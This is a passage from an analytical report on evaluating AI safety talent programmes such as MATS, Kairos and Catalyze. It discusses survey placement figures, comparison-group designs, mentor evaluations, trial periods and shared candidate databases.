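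Other residents had more independence but probably less supervision. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, wrote a management course and began testing it. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who want to enter the field. A stranger can see that the workshop took place and how many people came, but it is harder to tell whether Lifland and Brinton invited the right people, or how they dealt with problems, unless a mentor followed the project closely.

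As of early December, there were no published placement results. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles at impactful organisations within 12 months, by the end of August 2027. Selected residents could continue for three more months. Some residents may already have found jobs, but a list of summer projects can't show whether employers now trust the residency's judgement.

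### Incubators

An incubator such as Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations, mainly has to convince funders rather than employers. It can watch two prospective co-founders disagree about a plan, or see whether a founder drops an idea after potential users say they don't want it. Funders would find it hard to learn these things from a proposal. But founders at this stage have usually not yet fired anyone or kept an organisation going through a bad year.

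Little public information exists on how many applicants Catalyze accepts or how the founders it supports fare. A new organisation's first grant is also a weak measure of an incubator's success. If the funder relied on the incubator's recommendation, the grant mostly shows that the funder trusts the incubator.

Research fellowships also produce founders. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the fellowship. Jesse Hoogland, whose organisation Timaeus studies how AI models develop during training, thought its research agenda would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later. Founders' memories are imperfect evidence of a fellowship's effect.

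Kairos (2026) thinks existing incubators do little for non-technical projects, and plans to open one for them in early 2027. It has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, so its programmes will have considerable influence on whom the field notices.

### What the placement figures measure

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gives a similar figure from an earlier survey, in which 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. Only 72 people replied, or 46% of alumni from the first four programmes. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably below 78%, because people who leave a field are less likely to answer its surveys, but above 36%, because some of those who didn't reply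 had surely stayed.

Instead of surveying alumni of its programmes, Kairos had an AI agent search for them and then checked each result by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. The count was careful, but Kairos didn't say how many people had gone through the programmes. One of them, SPAR, expected to take well over 500 people from 6,000 applications in a single round in 2026.

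*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined what 17 programmes publish about their results. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None compared its participants with similar people who had not taken part. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, has no stake in the programmes but offers to help design a study, and so has some interest in showing that the field needs one. ML4Good, which runs short courses and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing its own assessment and promised to try a comparison group with its next intake.

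Without such a comparison, a high placement rate may mostly reflect who a programme admits. In MATS's survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People this committed might have entered AI safety anyway. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* recalled that the camp admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, while MATS admitted around 3% in 2023. Because of this difference in selection, MATS's alumni would probably get more jobs even if neither programme taught anything.

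Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety careers sooner, not only to reach those who would never have entered the field otherwise. Among alumni, 14% reported that MATS sped up their publications by one to six months, and 10% by more than six months. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, so outsiders can't check them.

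A programme could also help employers even if it taught nothing and every fellow would have found a job anyway. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* sought people to review more than 10,000 applications through interviews, code reviews and calls to referees. If employers can rely on that work, they don't each have to repeat it. Thomas-Walters agreed this is a real benefit and suggested measuring it by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

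### A comparison group for teaching

The obvious comparison group for fellows is applicants who nearly got in. Suppose two programmes each follow up both groups after 18 months.

| | Fellows in AI safety jobs | Near misses in AI safety jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Programme B | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

A programme can have a better placement rate than another yet change far fewer careers. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above an admission cut-off with those just below it, a method known as regression discontinuity. Since scores are imprecise, the two groups should be much alike, apart from whether they took part. Programmes could use public profiles instead of surveys to see who works in AI safety, but they would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

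According to MATS's own figures, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had passed the second stage in the normal way. Just clearing that cut-off therefore barely improved an applicant's chances of a place, so comparing applicants just above and below it would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effect. Researchers would learn more by comparing the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones left on the waiting list.

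One round would still have too few people for a reliable comparison. Mentors ranked 147 applicants for experimental research and MATS made about 120 offers in all subjects, so the waiting list had at least 27 people. If 80% of 120 fellows and 60% of 27 people on the waiting list later worked in AI safety, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 20 points. Combining four similar rounds would halve the margin of error.

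Also, some near misses will get into other fellowships, so the comparison would show what MATS adds over an applicant's next-best option, rather than over doing nothing. The result would apply mainly to people near the cut-off. A commenter from ML4Good expected the best three of its 15 participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates wouldn't show what the programme did for those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help, but accepted that the method is better for deciding whether to add places than whether a programme should exist.

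Fellows also leave with a mentor's reference and a well-known name on their CV, which could get them a job even if they had learned nothing. To separate the effect of these credentials from that of the teaching, a programme could choose between equally promising finalists by lottery and tell employers that everyone in the lottery had met its standard. One commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate to that effect, mainly to make a lottery fairer. If certified losers did almost as well as fellows, the certificate would matter more than the teaching.

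Kidd objected to choosing fellows by lottery because volunteer mentors want to pick their own and because, with very capable AI possibly a few years away, MATS can't accept a weaker intake. MATS's most important results also take six to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected, and its reasons for not doing that are much weaker.

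Even a successful comparison would leave out the employer's side. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field hasn't gained a worker, even though the fellow's career has changed. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without this candidate.

### Better evaluations and longer observation

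Employers told MATS Research they would like every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS already collects mentor ratings, so the new step would be to give employers a version that lets them compare fellows.

Such evaluations could easily become as uninformative as professors' letters, because mentors like the people they have worked with and programmes want good placement figures. An employer would learn more if each evaluation also showed the mentor's average score and how many people that mentor had rated. Mentors may also understand the criteria differently. A commenter who had run a failed technical hiring round in industry found that the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, and that the final score had hidden this. Asking two people to rate the same fellow separately would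 expose such differences.

Some employers wanted to observe fellows for longer than three months. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Four weeks should be enough to notice someone who misses deadlines or can't run an experiment. That is probably too short for subtler judgements, since Open Philanthropy's assessors in 2018 mostly needed about two months to see who suited the job.

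First impressions of researchers can be badly wrong. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers at the outset and again with hindsight. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher initially rated the two who turned out strongest as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

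A programme could combine the two ideas by observing 100 people for four weeks and then keeping 25 for another eight. That takes 600 person-weeks of supervised work, compared with 1,200 if all 100 stay for 12 weeks. MATS's extension and the Generator Residency's extra three months use the same principle with a longer first stage. But a four-week cut might remove people who start slowly, and it would put off anyone who would have to leave a secure job for a one-in-four chance of staying.

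### Practice with real decisions

People who want to implement policy can get realistic practice through government placements, which Horizon already offers. A short course can't replace them. Two Generator residents, for example, planned an eight-day programme in Washington for 15 technical professionals. It would introduce them to policy work and useful contacts, but it would end long before anyone could see them get a measure adopted. A placement can also fail if the office gives the fellow only routine work, or if a hiring freeze leaves no job at the end of it.

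Would-be grantmakers could practise with small budgets. Kairos and Constellation's ideas for residents included a travel-grant programme and a shared fund for computing, each with a trial round of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar on a larger scale when it takes on temporary assessors, though mainly to allocate its money, not to test job candidates.

A dozen small grants are too few to judge someone by how the projects turn out, because luck matters so much. An experienced grantmaker could instead read the person's written reasons for each decision, including the rejections, before anyone knows the results. This would only test how well the person assesses proposals, so a trial for active grantmaking should include a search for a founder.

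### Shared lists and a common exam

A programme that turns down a strong applicant for lack of space could pass the name on to others. 80,000 Hours has shared candidates' survey answers with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders in AI safety, but employers still had to check these self-descriptions. With help from MATS and Constellation, Kairos is piloting a database called Talent Commons that would also include what programmes learned from applications and observed work. Candidates must consent, and they can see their profile, add to it or leave.

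Organisations might not trust one another's assessments enough to use them. If they do, one mistake could count against a candidate in every later application. Someone who clashed with a mentor in their first fellowship, for example, might never get a second chance. Kairos could reduce this risk by dating each assessment, naming its author and letting the candidate reply. It could also share only positive assessments, such as "met the bar but there was no place", although employers might then doubt candidates without one.

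The former Presidential Management Fellowship used a national assessment to test whether graduates could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate with others, and federal agencies all accepted the result. AI safety has no equivalent, though Kairos would like to build a single application system for research programmes on top of Talent Commons. That would save applicants time but, unlike a common exam, would still let each programme apply its own standard.

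The American scheme served a single employer, the federal government, while AI safety organisations would have to agree on what to test and then accept the result. Otherwise the exam would just add another stage. A common exam would also give candidates fewer chances. If three programmes each have a 50% chance of overlooking a good applicant, and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook about one in eight, whereas a single exam with the same error rate would shut out half. Organisations could keep most of the benefit by letting people who pass skip the first round of any application, while still letting those who fail apply in the usual way.
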